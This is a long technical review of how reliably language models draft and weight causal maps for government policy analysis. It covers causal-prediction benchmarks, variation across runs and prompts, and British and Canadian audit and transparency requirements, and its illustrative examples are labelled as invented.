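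This gap exaggerates the lean. The interventionist side was right in 58% of the cases, so a model that guessed in those proportions would be right in 58% of those cases and 42% of the others, a gap of about 15 points, even though it leaned no further than the published results. The direction of errors is a better measure, and it shows the closed models leaning towards intervention by 2.3 on average, against 7.3 for the open models. When the researchers compared equal numbers of cases of similar difficulty, the accuracy gap was still 9.5 points, but a model that had correctly learned the balance of the literature would also lean on a balanced set. The evidence supports a modest lean in many models but doesn't show whether it comes from ideology or from what economists tend to publish.

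Choosing one of the exceptions would not give a department a neutral map. Claude Opus 4.6's errors leaned towards the market side, and only four of the other 19 models leaned further in either direction. Even a small lean matters more in a map than in a single answer, because unrelated errors partly cancel when the effects of several links are added up, while errors that all favour one side accumulate. A team could mark the contested links before asking the model for any signs, and have people from both sides review them.

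### Designing a study of a policy

*InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could work out how to measure a policy's effect, using 744 published studies of real policies on subjects such as taxes, housing and health. For each study, the model received the policy's name, country, dates and aim, along with a description of the available data. It had to choose one of five statistical methods and define the policy variable, the outcome, the groups to compare and the other factors to adjust for. It also had to predict the effect's direction and explain how the policy would produce it.

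Another model marked each answer against the published design, out of 45 points. To limit the influence of memory, the main test used only the 74 studies published in 2025. GPT-5.1 scored highest of the 12 models:

| Part of the answer | Points | GPT-5.1 alone | GPT-5.1 as cooperating agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical method | 10 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Policy variable | 10 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Groups to compare | 10 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
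| Factors to adjust for | 5 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Outcome | 5 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| Reasons for the method | 2 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Direction and explanation | 3 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| **Total** | **45** | **0.58** | **0.67** |

The last column comes from STRIDES, which divides the work among seven agents that all run on the same model. One proposes a theory, another chooses the method, and others find suitable data, create a small practice dataset and run the analysis on it. A critic sends back faulty designs, and the last agent writes up the result. STRIDES raised the total scores of the 12 models by 15% to 25%. The extra computing explains only part of the gain, because picking the best of six separate answers, which uses a similar amount of computing, raised GPT-5.1's score only from 0.58 to 0.62.

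Nearly two thirds of GPT-5.1's gain came from naming the outcome and the factors to adjust for. Its choice of method, which determines whether a study can support a causal claim, hardly improved. The marking for method is strict, since a valid method earns no points if it differs from the one used in the paper.

Direction and explanation together are worth only 3 of the 45 points, so the total is a poor measure of whether a model would get the sign of a link right. Cooperation did not reliably help with this part either. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for it fell from 0.43 to 0.23 with cooperation. One reason may be that the STRIDES researchers instruct the agent that invents the practice data to build in an effect that matches the theory. Running the analysis can then expose a broken method, but it cannot show that the theory has the wrong sign. Agents would need real data to check a causal map.

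### Remembered results, narrow subjects and single links

Some of the models had probably been trained on the studies whose findings they were predicting. GPT-5.1 scored 0.75 on the older InterveneBench papers and 0.58 on those from 2025, a difference Shi and colleagues attribute to memorization. Given only the question, Gemini 3.1 Pro could name the title, an author and the journal for 53 of 68 EconCausal papers. It also had the highest score, 80.6%, when the sign of an effect differed between settings, but that score may partly reflect recall.

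Lee and colleagues found no reliable link between whether a model could name a paper and whether it answered the paper's question correctly, though a model can memorize a result without memorizing who published it. They also built 101 new pairs in which the target paper appeared after August 2025. Closed models scored an average of 4.7 points lower on these, with Gemini 3.1 Pro 8.4 points lower, while open models scored slightly higher. The new pairs cover somewhat different studies, so the drop can't be attributed to memory alone.

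A stronger test is to have models forecast results published after their training data ended. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, did this by giving models the plans that economists had registered before their studies. GPT-6 Astra, the newest model she tested, answered 862 questions from 21 papers with a typical error of 0.053 standard deviations, which would be less than one mark on an exam where scores have a standard deviation of 15 marks. Predicting the average effect from the other papers gave a typical error of 0.082. The renaming tests raised the concern that models only recite published results, and this is good evidence that their knowledge of what works goes further.

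Vivalt scored predictions of an effect's size, not its sign. Asking for size may suit causal maps better, because a model can predict an effect close to zero without having to declare it absent. She also asked for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time, and the ranges from five of the six models contained it in 75% to 83% of cases. An analyst could leave out a link, or mark it as doubtful, when the forecast is tiny or the range includes zero.

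The result may not hold for all policies or all ways of using a model. Of the 39 papers Vivalt started with, 37 used random assignment. The other two covered school phone bans and limits on buying sugary drinks with food benefits, which are closer to what governments usually decide. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 imitate the participants in 70 American survey experiments. An earlier version of that work by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *AI Forecasting*, reported a correlation of 0.85 between the predicted and real effects. But survey answers are much easier to imitate than behavior such as getting vaccinated. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) reports that simulated participants in vaccination trials misjudged vaccination rates by up to 75 percentage points and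 gave effects that varied erratically in sign and size.

The two benchmarks also cover a narrow range of subjects. A third of the EconCausal papers come from finance journals, and only 18 of the 744 InterveneBench studies concern the environment. Neither benchmark tests how well a model would judge whether each link is positive or negative in a causal map of flood defences or fish stocks.

Both tests also score one effect at a time. If a model predicts the sign of each link correctly 84% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 3% chance of getting every sign right in a map of 20 links. As the road map showed, some of those errors would be harmless and others would reverse the advice. Zhao and colleagues make a related criticism of causal benchmarks in general, arguing that real analysis involves many causes and effects of different strengths, with evidence spread over several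 long documents.

The correct answer about a study's finding can be the wrong sign for a link in a causal map, because a study usually measures a policy's total effect, while a link should show only its direct effect. For example, if economists found that widening roads left congestion unchanged, the correct answer in EconCausal would be "none". The map would still need a negative link from road capacity to congestion, along with the path through extra traffic that cancels it out. To test the whole map, researchers would have to run it with the policy in place and compare the forecast with a study that nobody had used to build it.

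## Repeated runs, reworded prompts and numerical weights

Comparing a map's forecast with a published study tests only that map. If the language model draws the map again, the links and the forecast may change. A department therefore needs to know how much its map depends on the run, the wording of the prompt and the choice of model.

### Measuring the difference between two maps

Suppose an analyst submits the same report and prompt twice. One run gives 30 links, the other gives 28, and 18 links appear in both. Together the runs contain 30 + 28 − 18 = 40 different links, so their overlap (the Jaccard index) is 18 ÷ 40 = 0.45.

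The overlap does not identify which links keep coming back. To find them, the analyst needs more runs and a count for each link. These are invented counts from ten runs on a report about free bus travel for teenagers:

| Link | Runs with + | Runs with − | Runs without the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free travel→bus journeys | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Free travel→walking | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Free travel→car journeys | 0 | 5 | 5 |
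| Bus journeys→car journeys | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The link to walking appears in eight runs, but its sign varies among them. If the analyst keeps only links that appear in more than half of the runs, both links to car journeys will be dropped, and the final map will show no effect on cars. Yet if each run contains one of the two, all ten runs show free travel reducing car journeys and differ only in whether they include the step in between. So it is also worth counting the runs in which any path leads from the policy to the outcome, and recording the sign of that path.

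Different names for the same variable, such as "bus journeys" in one run and "bus use" in the next, can make identical maps look unstable, just as they hid agreement in the tests of text extraction. Liu, Yang and Jalali (2025), in *Measuring Similarity in Causal Graphs*, had GPT-4o mini generate 2,000 variations of a small causal loop diagram and compared them with the original on nine measures. One measure that relies on exact node names gave most of the maps a score of 0. The researchers had asked for a wide range of variations, so this result shows how the measure behaves, not how stable the model is.

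Matching by meaning can err in the other direction, by scoring different maps as similar. In a two-node example, Liu and colleagues changed "student enrollment" to "student demand", and a measure of similarity in meaning gave the new map 0.95 out of 1. When they changed "student enrollment" to "number of ice creams" instead, the map still scored 0.73, partly because the other node had stayed the same. An analyst who accepts matches too easily will overstate the map's stability.

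### The same prompt, run again

In *On the variability of generative artificial intelligence methods in conceptual modeling*, Flandre, Daumas and Giabbanelli (2026) measured how much a model's links change when the prompt stays the same. The task was to join maps, as a department would need to do if it mapped a long report chapter by chapter. They took three parts of a published map of the causes of obesity and had six models from DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI connect each pair, using three methods. They ran each version of the prompt five times.

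| Method | Average overlap between runs |
|---|---|
| Ask for links between the two maps, then ask the model to check them | 0.998 |
| Ask for related concepts until the list settles, then ask for links and check them | 0.9996 |
| Branch out from each concept to new ones until one matches the other map | 0.077 |

With the branching method, five runs together contained about four times as many different links as a single run. Flandre and colleagues suggest that small early differences grow as later steps build on them. That can't be the whole explanation, because the method that builds a list of concepts also takes several steps, yet its results hardly varied. The branching prompt also constrains the model less, since it contains only concept names and asks for creative suggestions.

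Randomness explained up to 96% of the variation in the study's results. That maximum came from the branching method with one DeepSeek model, whose results varied little. The method recovered only about 4% of the true connections on average, and its score changed between runs in just 53 of 288 test conditions. The 96% is therefore a share of a small amount of variation and does not mean that 96% of a map is random.

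The near-perfect overlap of the other two methods does not show that their links were good. With the simplest method, the models' links averaged 91% accuracy, while the same number of random links scored 100%. The scoring counts two nodes as connected if any path joins them, and several hundred links will join almost all the nodes. The researchers acknowledge that the high random score partly reflects the number of links allowed.

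Switching models can change a map far more than repeating a run does. *LLMs build inconsistent knowledge graphs from one immune-checkpoint corpus* gave four models the same 9,978 medical abstracts and the same prompt. Any two of the resulting networks of medical relationships overlapped by only 0.06 to 0.11. Most of the links were still correct, with human experts putting each model's precision between 0.85 and 1.00. The models had mostly selected different true claims from the same abstracts. This should matter less for a ten-page report than for thousands of abstracts, but if a department maps a whole literature with one model, what the map includes will depend on which model it used.

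Models can also disagree about whether a link exists. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) compares causal graphs from several language models with graphs that algorithms learned from data. The language models agreed less than the algorithms about which links exist but more about which way the arrows point.

There is still little evidence on repeated runs. *Large Causal Models from Large Language Models* (2025) describes a large program for building causal maps and lists repeat runs as future work, although the program's developers expect little variation. Flandre and colleagues found that studies using language models for this kind of modelling often ran each test once or a few times.

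### Forty policies, five ways of asking

Wording can change the sign of a link. In a test by He (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, four models answered questions about 40 real policies whose effects economists and other social scientists had already measured. Each question had five versions:

1. A plain question.
2. The same question, after telling the model that it is an experienced econometrician.
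3. A request to think step by step about causes and other explanations before answering.
4. A template with headings for the causal mechanisms, other explanations and prediction.
5. A question that begins with a false consensus, namely that some analysts think the policy had no meaningful effect.

Each model answered every version ten times, which makes 40 × 4 × 5 × 10 = 8,000 trials. Overall, 79.6% of the answers were correct.

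| Prompt | All 40 policies | The 26 policies with three possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| False consensus | 57.1% | 34.2% |
| Expert persona | 68.6% | 53.3% |
| Plain question | 80.8% | 72.0% |
| Step by step | 95.5% | 93.1% |
| Structured template | 96.1% | 94.0% |

The column for the 26 policies is the better guide. The other 14 had yes-or-no questions, and the correct answer was always "no". The models got 98.7% of these right, but a program that always answered "no" would have got them all. For the 26, the model had to choose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change, and "no significant change" was never correct. The false consensus therefore pushed the models towards the right answer for the 14 policies and the wrong one for the 26. Following it is still a serious weakness, because consultation papers often contain claims that a policy made no difference. Models also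 copied false signs in the EconCausal tests.

The choice of model mattered about as much as the wording. GPT-5.2 got 96.3% of all answers right, Claude Sonnet 4.5 79.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 74.7% and GPT-4.1 67.6%. On the 26 harder policies, GPT-5.2 averaged 94.3% over all five prompts, so even the false consensus cannot have misled it very often. Sensitivity to wording therefore varies between models, and the current ones may be less sensitive. But newer models do not always do better on this test, since Opus 4.6 scored lower than the older Sonnet 4.5.

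The main conclusion of He's paper is that models fail when a result is counter-intuitive. For example, when a set of day-care centres began fining parents for late pick-ups, more parents came late. The evidence that intuitiveness is the dominant factor is weak. On the 26 policies, accuracy was 68.2% for obvious results and 69.0% for counter-intuitive ones. The paper also cites a figure of 0.671, the share of the remaining variation due to differences between policies. But the statistical model already included the intuitiveness categories, so this figure measures the differences that those categories did not explain.

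Compared with asking the plain question, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points on obvious results but only 13.8 points on counter-intuitive ones. With it, the models got 83.8% of the counter-intuitive cases right and about 97% of the others, so counter-intuitive results seem to account for many of the remaining errors.

Many of the errors on obvious cases may have a simpler cause. The prompts ask what would have happened if the policy had *not* been introduced. If a scheme raised school attendance, the correct answer is "decrease", and a model that reports the scheme's effect will get the sign wrong. When the correct answer was "increase", 72% of the wrong answers were "decrease". He attributes these reversals to intuition, but misreading the word "not" would also produce them. An analyst building a map can avoid the problem by asking directly what the policy raises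 or lowers.

The test also has limits that matter for policy use. The researcher decided which results were obvious and which were counter-intuitive, and three people who predicted the outcomes as a check had an agreement of only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some of the answers counted as correct are still disputed, such as the effect of laws on carrying concealed guns. All 40 studies were prominent enough that they were probably in the models' training data, so accuracy could be lower on a little-known policy.

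### Rewording the prompt for a whole map

Researchers noticed this sensitivity early. Long, Schuster and Piché (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Build Causal Graphs?*, tested GPT-3 on four small medical graphs. For every possible arrow, GPT-3 scored one statement implying that the arrow exists and one implying that it does not. The researchers then put a source in front of the statements, such as "According to medical doctors":

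| Source named in the prompt | Alcohol graph | Cancer graph | Diabetes graph | Obesity graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 75% | 67% | 75% |
| Medical doctors | 83% | 100% | 33% | 75% |
| Medical studies | 67% | 100% | 42% | 75% |
| Big Pharma | 50% | 58% | 50% | 58% |

Naming doctors in the prompt improved GPT-3's results on two graphs, worsened them on one and made no difference on the fourth. Changing "causes" to "increases the risk of", or "alcohol" to "excessive alcohol consumption", also changed the results. A graph of four variables has only 12 possible arrows, so one changed answer moves the score by about eight points. GPT-3 is long out of date, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

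Few researchers have since reworded prompts for a whole map, and even fewer for maps drawn from policy documents. The largest test, by Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, covers 12 open models and six published graphs with 7 to 186 nodes. The models had no document to read and had to decide, for every ordered pair of variables, whether the first directly causes the second. The five versions of the prompt ranged from bare variable names to definitions, worked examples and a request for brief reasoning.

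No version of the prompt was best for every model and graph. Changing the prompt mostly traded precision against recall, and the maps had too many links with every version. On a graph about the condition of rivers, the larger models had an average precision of 0.22 and recall of 0.60. A model with those scores would find six of every ten real links and add more than 20 false ones. The larger models' average F1 fell from 0.68 on the smallest graph, which some models may have seen in training, to 0.03 on the largest.

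Many of the false links were indirect or reversed. The models wrongly accepted 40% of the pairs in which the cause acts only through another variable and 36% of the pairs in which the arrow should point the other way, compared with 28% of other pairs with no direct link. As in the carbon tax example, the indirect links would make a fuzzy cognitive map count the same effect twice. Asking the model how sure it was did not help much, because it gave at least 80% confidence to more than four in five of the indirect and reversed links it wrongly accepted.

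Some map-building tasks are less sensitive to wording. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) used language models to refine an incomplete graph that an algorithm had drawn from data. Results were similar under three detailed prompts and got worse mainly under a minimal one that only asked for causal relations. The starting graph probably helped because it left the models fewer decisions to make.

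Extracting a map from a text gives the model a source to follow, but the prompt still affects the result. White and Barbrook-Johnson could change the length of a list of causal claims by changing a number in the prompt. Using the same model and article, Panda and colleagues got a map of 12 nodes without detailed instructions and one of 15 nodes with them.

A prompt that works well may also need retesting when the model changes. When Flandre and colleagues asked directly for links, GPT-4o's results depended partly on whether the prompt presented the maps as lists or as tables of numbers, while GPT-5's depended mainly on the examples and explanations. Adding an example to the prompt raised precision by about 0.03 on average and lowered recall by about the same amount, so it helps if the team can add missing links more easily than it can remove false ones.

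### Asking a model for weights

A map's weights can be unstable even when its links are stable. *Linear-LLM-SCM* (Yamaoka, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested weights separately by giving models the correct links and asking only for the numbers. It used seven published graphs on subjects including food security and stocks. For each node, the model wrote an equation with a coefficient for every direct cause. Each coefficient is the change in the effect when that cause rises by one unit. The researchers compared the models' coefficients with ones statisticians had estimated from data. They ran each of four models 25 times on every graph, with the temperature set to zero.

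Many researchers set the temperature to zero to get the same answer every time. *CauTion* (2026), for example, describes a program that does this "to ensure deterministic outputs". But Yamaoka and colleagues found that the three larger models they tested still gave varying coefficients at this setting. They suggest that the cause may be the model providers' hardware or software, which users can't control.

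The coefficients depend on units, but the weights in a fuzzy cognitive map do not have any. The more relevant result is therefore whether a model ranked the causes of each node in the right order of strength. These are the average ranking scores over the 25 runs for two of the graphs, one of them about cachexia, a wasting syndrome:

| Graph | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.4 |
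|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cachexia | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Food security | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 |

The averages are consistent with scoring each run 1 if it ranked the causes in the right order and 0 if it did not. If that is how runs were scored, GPT-5.4 got the order right in 16 of 25 runs on cachexia and 24 of 25 on food security. An analyst who asked once about cachexia would have had about a one in three chance of getting a wrong order. The small Llama model was the most consistent of the four models, but it was wrong in every run on these two graphs.

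Mistakes in the links can also spoil the weights. Yamaoka and colleagues took a graph about spending and added one false link, in four different versions. The table gives the ranking score, where higher is better, and the error in the coefficients, where lower is better:

| Model | Ranking score, correct graph | Ranking score, one false link | Error, correct graph | Error, one false link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
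| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.52 | 6.20 to 7.32 | 1.00 | 1.24 to 1.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.00 | 6.00 to 7.00 | 2.05 | 2.06 to 2.48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.56 | 5.36 to 6.68 | 1.55 | 1.70 to 2.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.36 | 6.00 to 6.96 | 1.96 | 0.90 to 1.74 |

Adding a false cause made the results worse in most cases, although a model could in principle have given it a coefficient near zero and left the others alone. GPT-5.4 was a partial exception. Its coefficients were closer to the truth with a false link than without one, but its ranking score usually fell. This was only one graph, so the exception may not hold elsewhere. If the general decline is typical of other models, a team that asks for links and weights together will get worse weights wherever the model has drawn too many links. It would be better to have people check the links first and then ask for the weights.

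### Models as stand-in experts

*Large language models as virtual experts?* (Memduhoğlu, Fulman and colleagues, 2026) compared the weights that six models and ten regional experts gave to 14 criteria for choosing the site of a solar power plant. It used a common procedure in which an expert compares the criteria two at a time, judging, for instance, whether sunshine matters more than distance from the grid. Comparing every pair of 14 criteria would take 91 judgements, so using a model could save experts a lot of time.

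The best combination of model and prompt had a correlation of 0.838 with the experts' combined weights, which the researchers describe as close to the usual agreement between experts. This figure probably overstates how well a team would do with a model chosen in advance, because the combination was selected from several tested against the same experts. The models tended to give too little weight to terrain and too much to infrastructure connections, so a planner using their weights might favour a steep site near a power line over a flat one further away. The study is only indirect evidence about the strength of causal links, because the weights express how much each criterion should count in a decision.

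The best prompt cast the model as a panel of experts, and it beat step-by-step reasoning. In the 40-policy test, however, the expert persona did worse than a plain question, and step-by-step reasoning did far better. The two results do not contradict each other, because the tasks, models and exact wording all differed, but they mean that a department cannot assume a prompting rule from one task will work for another.

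Kandris, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-assisted elicitation of conditional probabilities in causal networks*, tested models on a causal network of how urban greening and drainage schemes affect flooding and local climate. The models estimated the probability that each cause, acting alone, would bring about its effect. These estimates varied little between repeated runs, and the finished networks ranked risks in a plausible order. But individual probabilities differed from the experts' values, and some errors carried through to later results when the researchers tested harsher climates and ageing infrastructure.

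Kandris and colleagues also gave open models a selected set of evidence to cite. These models did about as well as commercial ones, and their numbers were easier to trace. For a government, this is more promising than asking for a number alone, because a reviewer can check whether the evidence supports the number.

### Pooling answers from one model

When a model's answers vary, a natural solution is to ask many times and take the average or the majority. In *Step-by-Step Causality*, Ding, Ye-Hao and colleagues (2026) do this with simulated experts, each a prompt that gives the model a different way of thinking about causes. The experts vote on simple questions about each pair of variables, such as whether a hidden factor influences both. The researchers prove that the final answer becomes almost certain to be right as the panel grows, if each expert is right more than half the time and the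 experts' errors are approximately independent.

Ding and colleagues assume that each expert's errors come from its own internal workings. This assumption is the weak point. If the prompts run on the same model, the experts share its training and probably many of its mistakes. If 11 experts are each right 70% of the time and make unrelated errors, their majority will be right about 92% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority will be right 70% of the time, however many experts there are.

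The 40-policy test measured how much majority voting over plain repeats improves accuracy. If each answer had had an independent 79.6% chance of being right, a majority of ten would have been right about 97% of the time, but the actual figure was 80.5%. On the counter-intuitive cases with three possible answers, voting raised accuracy only from 69.0% to 71.9%. When the models were wrong, they mostly repeated the same wrong answer. Simulated experts with different roles might disagree more usefully than plain repeats, but the test did not include them.

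Pooling repeated runs can still help. If a weight varies between 0.4 and 0.8 from run to run, the average of 25 runs will be much steadier than any single run. But the average keeps any bias the runs share, such as underrating terrain.

Pooling different models should add more information. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd*, argue for building causal maps from many contributors, possibly including language models, and note that the method depends on diverse and independent judgements. In their small study, 20 people rated the links in a medical network, and their answers and confidence varied widely. Models from one company are less diverse than those people. *Consistency in causal reasoning for large language models* reports that answers about HIV treatment mostly agreed within a family of models but less between families, especially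 on questions about what would have happened otherwise. Ten answers from one family should therefore count for much less than ten from unrelated models. Even unrelated models learn from much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies.

Agreement between prompts or between models can help a team decide which links to check. Kumar and colleagues found that it predicted whether a link was right better than the model's stated confidence did, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Their models also shared a tendency to accept indirect links, which agreement alone would not reveal.

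Ding and colleagues use a tougher check. The program presents an argument for the opposite answer, asks the experts again, and lowers the confidence score if the answer changes. This could expose weakly held links, but the false-consensus prompt shows that a model may also abandon a correct answer under pressure. A changed answer is therefore a reason to have a person check the evidence, not to delete the link.

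### When every run gives the same wrong answer

The clearest examples of stable errors come from outside policy. *When Stability Fails* (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on selecting genes from experimental data. In a test of repeated runs, all three returned the same genes each time, with an overlap of 1.00. When the researchers reworded the prompt, Claude's lists still matched, but Gemini's two lists had an overlap of only 0.15. A team choosing a model by stability alone would have chosen Claude, even though its list on one task shared no genes with the list from a standard statistical program.

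Omissions can be just as consistent across runs. In *Reliability of Large Language Models for Design Synthesis* (2026), Claude produced very similar software diagrams from the same prompt, but several of them repeatedly lacked critical relationships. Counting how often each link appears cannot reveal one that is always missing, so someone has to compare the map with the source or with a map drawn by people.

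Fitting the weights to data does not remove the problem if a language model produced the data. In *LLM for the development of FCM*, Kafantaris (2026) had a model score 1,505 Greek hotel reviews for overall satisfaction and for nine aspects of the stay, such as staff and noise. A program then fitted the weights of a fuzzy cognitive map to those scores. The weights hardly changed when the program used different parts of the data. For example, the weight from staff to satisfaction was 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.01. Among the 38 hotels with at least ten reviews, predicted satisfaction had a correlation of 0.81 with the hotels' star ratings, which provides some outside support.

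However, an earlier attempt with a much smaller model had also given good results, even though that model was inventing and mislabelling what the reviews said. Kafantaris points out that a map built on invalid labels would still have passed the statistical tests. Reading the labels on no more than 20 examples was enough to reveal the problem.

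## Audit requirements and experience in government

In the hotel study, reading about twenty labels exposed a fault that the statistical tests would have missed. Governments already have rules about who should do this kind of checking, what they should record and who signs the result, and several would apply to a causal map drafted by a language model.

### What the AQuA Book requires

The *AQuA Book* contains Britain's main rules for government analysis. The Government Analysis Function, which brings together analysts across the civil service, revised it in 2025, partly to cover artificial intelligence. The book defines a model as "a tool used to study, or understand, a part of the real world", which includes a causal map. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, which a team must either follow or explain why it did not.

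| Rule | Force | What it would mean for a machine-made map |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the analyst checks the work | Shall | A second person reviews the links |
| All analysis has user documentation | Shall | The team keeps a written account of its methods and checks |
| The analyst describes the limits on use | Shall | The team warns, for example, that the forecast gives a direction and not litres of petrol |
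| The team logs each assumption, its effect, its reliability and who signed it off | Should | Each link and weight has an entry |
| The analyst considers how to test a ready-made AI model, for instance against known answers | Should | The team scores the model's links against a list that people made from some of the same documents |

The log of assumptions would take the most work. The combined map that Panda and colleagues drew from one newspaper article has 52 links, so its log would need at least 52 entries, each with an estimate of how much that link matters, which a team can calculate by varying the weights. In the road example, the team would record the weight of the link from capacity to traffic as 0.5 and note that the advice reverses above about 0.80.

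The Government Analysis Function treats most AI models as "black boxes", whose inner workings are hard to see or explain, and puts more weight on checks by subject experts. Anyone can still read the links in a map that such a model drafts and, if the model extracted them from documents, look up the passages behind them. Direct querying fits the rules less well, because the model's answer is the only evidence for a link until someone finds a study.

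The amount of checking should match the risk. A new method needs more, and analysis that is only a small part of the evidence needs less. White and Barbrook-Johnson advise using these preliminary maps to open workshop discussions, and a brief review may be enough for that. A map whose forecast supports a tax change would need much more checking.

### Which maps the public would hear about

British departments must also publish records of some of the algorithms they use. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) applies this duty to tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions that affect people. It normally excludes analytical models that support broad policymaking, and gives models under the AQuA Book as a typical example.

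A department could therefore use the same language model and prompt for two maps and have to publish a record for only one. If the model extracts causal claims from consultation responses and officials use the result, the department probably needs a record, because the policy lists analysing consultation submissions as an example. If the model extracts claims about fuel duty from journal papers, the department probably doesn't need a record, although it can publish one voluntarily. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, notes that Parliament's Public Accounts Committee has found departments slow to use the register even where it applies.

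Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making has a similar limit. It requires federal departments to assess the impact of an automated system before they use it and to publish the results. It covers systems that make administrative decisions about particular people or businesses, or help officials make them. A map that helped ministers set fuel duty would not decide anyone's case, so the directive would probably not apply.

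The Government Analysis Function recommends that departments publish a list of their most important models at least once a year. But a department may leave out a model if the policy is still under development, and publishing the model itself is optional. An unpublished map could pass every internal check and still not be auditable in the sense used here, because no outsider could trace its links.

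### An audit record for one link

Suppose a department's map contains a negative link from fuel duty to petrol use. This is an audit record for that link. Everything in it, including the source, is invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Link | Fuel duty→petrol use, minus, weight −0.5 |
| Source and page | Evaluation of a past duty rise, page 34 |
| Quotation | "The increase in duty reduced petrol sales by 3% in the following year." |
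| Study design | Sales in one country before and after the rise, with no comparison group |
| Model version | Name and release date of the model, with its settings |
| Prompt | Full text, saved as version 4 |
| Share of runs | Minus in 17 of 20 runs, missing in 3 |
| Approval | Names of the analyst, the independent checker and the official who approved the map, with dates |

A checker can start by searching page 34 for the quotation. The search should be for the exact words, because GPT-4o shortened some of the passages that White and Barbrook-Johnson asked it to copy. It is also safer to have ordinary software find the quotation in the documents and fill in the file name and page number, since a language model might invent them.

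If the sentence is there, the checker knows that the evaluators made the claim, but not whether it is true. Crude oil may have become more expensive in the same year, and comparing sales before and after the duty rise cannot separate the two causes. The quotation is also about petrol sales, while the node in the map is petrol use. Drivers may have filled their tanks just before the rise or bought petrol across a border, so use may have fallen by less than 3%.

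The record doesn't justify the weight of −0.5. It needs another row giving the rule used to convert a 3% fall into a number between −1 and +1. A record for one link also doesn't show the map's other links. If they include a chain from fuel duty through pump prices to petrol use, the direct link may count the same effect twice, as in the carbon tax example.

The study design is a useful field, but a team should be careful about having a language model fill it in. Nesta's Policy Atlas tool finds and summarises research for officials. *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool* describes how the Policy Atlas team first had a language model rate documents out of five stars. The ratings were inconsistent, and users could not tell how the tool had reached them. The team now has a model sort each document into a category, such as systematic review or expert opinion,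 and then applies fixed scoring rules. It tested the sorting on 90 examples labelled by people.

That is a clear improvement, since a user can challenge a category more easily than a number of stars. However, the model sorts documents by title and abstract alone, and the rules give the same base score to randomised trials and to quasi-experimental studies, which imitate a trial statistically. Governments rarely set fuel duty at random, so such a score would not separate good studies of it from poor ones very well. Two sentences on how the researchers made the comparison would be more useful to a checker than the score.

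### Why the model's own explanation is weak evidence

The record has no field for the model's reasons. If asked to explain this link, a model would probably answer that higher prices discourage driving, which is sensible but could have come from thousands of texts about fuel taxes. The model may have drawn the link from its training data and then found a sentence to go with it.

*The Architect and the Clerk* (2026), a paper from the makers of the Causal Map software, argues that a model's training shapes its output in ways the model is probably unaware of, whatever it answers when asked. The paper does not test this claim, but GPT-5.2's explanation of a falsified finding in the EconCausal tests is a small piece of evidence for it.

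An analyst can check whether the link depends on the quoted passage by deleting the passage and rerunning the prompt. If the link then disappears from nearly all 20 runs, the model was probably relying on that passage. If it still appears in 15, either other passages support it or the model is supplying it from memory, and the analyst can find out which by reading the document.

The approver's name shows who is responsible for accepting the link, but not whether they read page 34. People may also accept a claim more readily when it comes with a clear explanation, so the checker could read the passage and write down the link it supports before seeing the model's version.

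### Checking thousands of links

*The Architect and the Clerk* shows how quickly a map can become too large for this kind of checking. The researchers had a language model extract every causal claim from 522 speeches by central bankers, about 3,900 pages, with a verbatim quotation for each. This produced 37,648 links. Checking them at one minute each would take a person about 17 working weeks. The researchers checked a selection of pages and links and adjusted the prompt until they were satisfied.

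Checking a random sample of links helps, but it can miss many errors. If a checker examines 100 random links and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, or around 1,100 wrong links in this file. For a map that someone will run, it makes more sense to first check the links that can change the advice, because a random sample would probably miss a single link that reverses a forecast.

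Quotations also don't show how a team merged factors with similar names. The central bank researchers chose 18 general labels, and software assigned each original name to the label closest in meaning, leaving out names that were not close enough to any label. One of their summary tables draws on 3,065 of the 37,648 links. With different labels, the same quotations could produce a different map. An auditor therefore needs a list of the names merged into each node and the names the software left out.

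Like any map extracted from text, this one shows what its sources believe, not how the economy works.

### Replaying a run and repeating it

Software can make the steps that produced a map exactly repeatable. Reinholtz, Shahroudi and Lawrence (2025) describe a notation for this in *LLM-Powered, Expert-Refined Causal Loop Diagramming via Pipeline Algebra*. An analyst writes the whole process as a chain of steps, each with a fixed type of input and output. A step may be a prompt to a language model, a calculation or a review by a person.

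The program stores the result of every step and reuses it when the same step recurs with the same input, without calling the model again. A replay therefore produces an identical map, even though a new request to the model might produce a different one. This helps with audits because an outsider can confirm that the published map came from the stored answers and see where people made changes.

But a replay only repeats the stored run. In the invented fuel duty record, three of the 20 runs lacked the link. If the department had stored one of those three, every replay would have left the link out, and the map would have looked stable. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve the problem either, because several models still varied at that setting.

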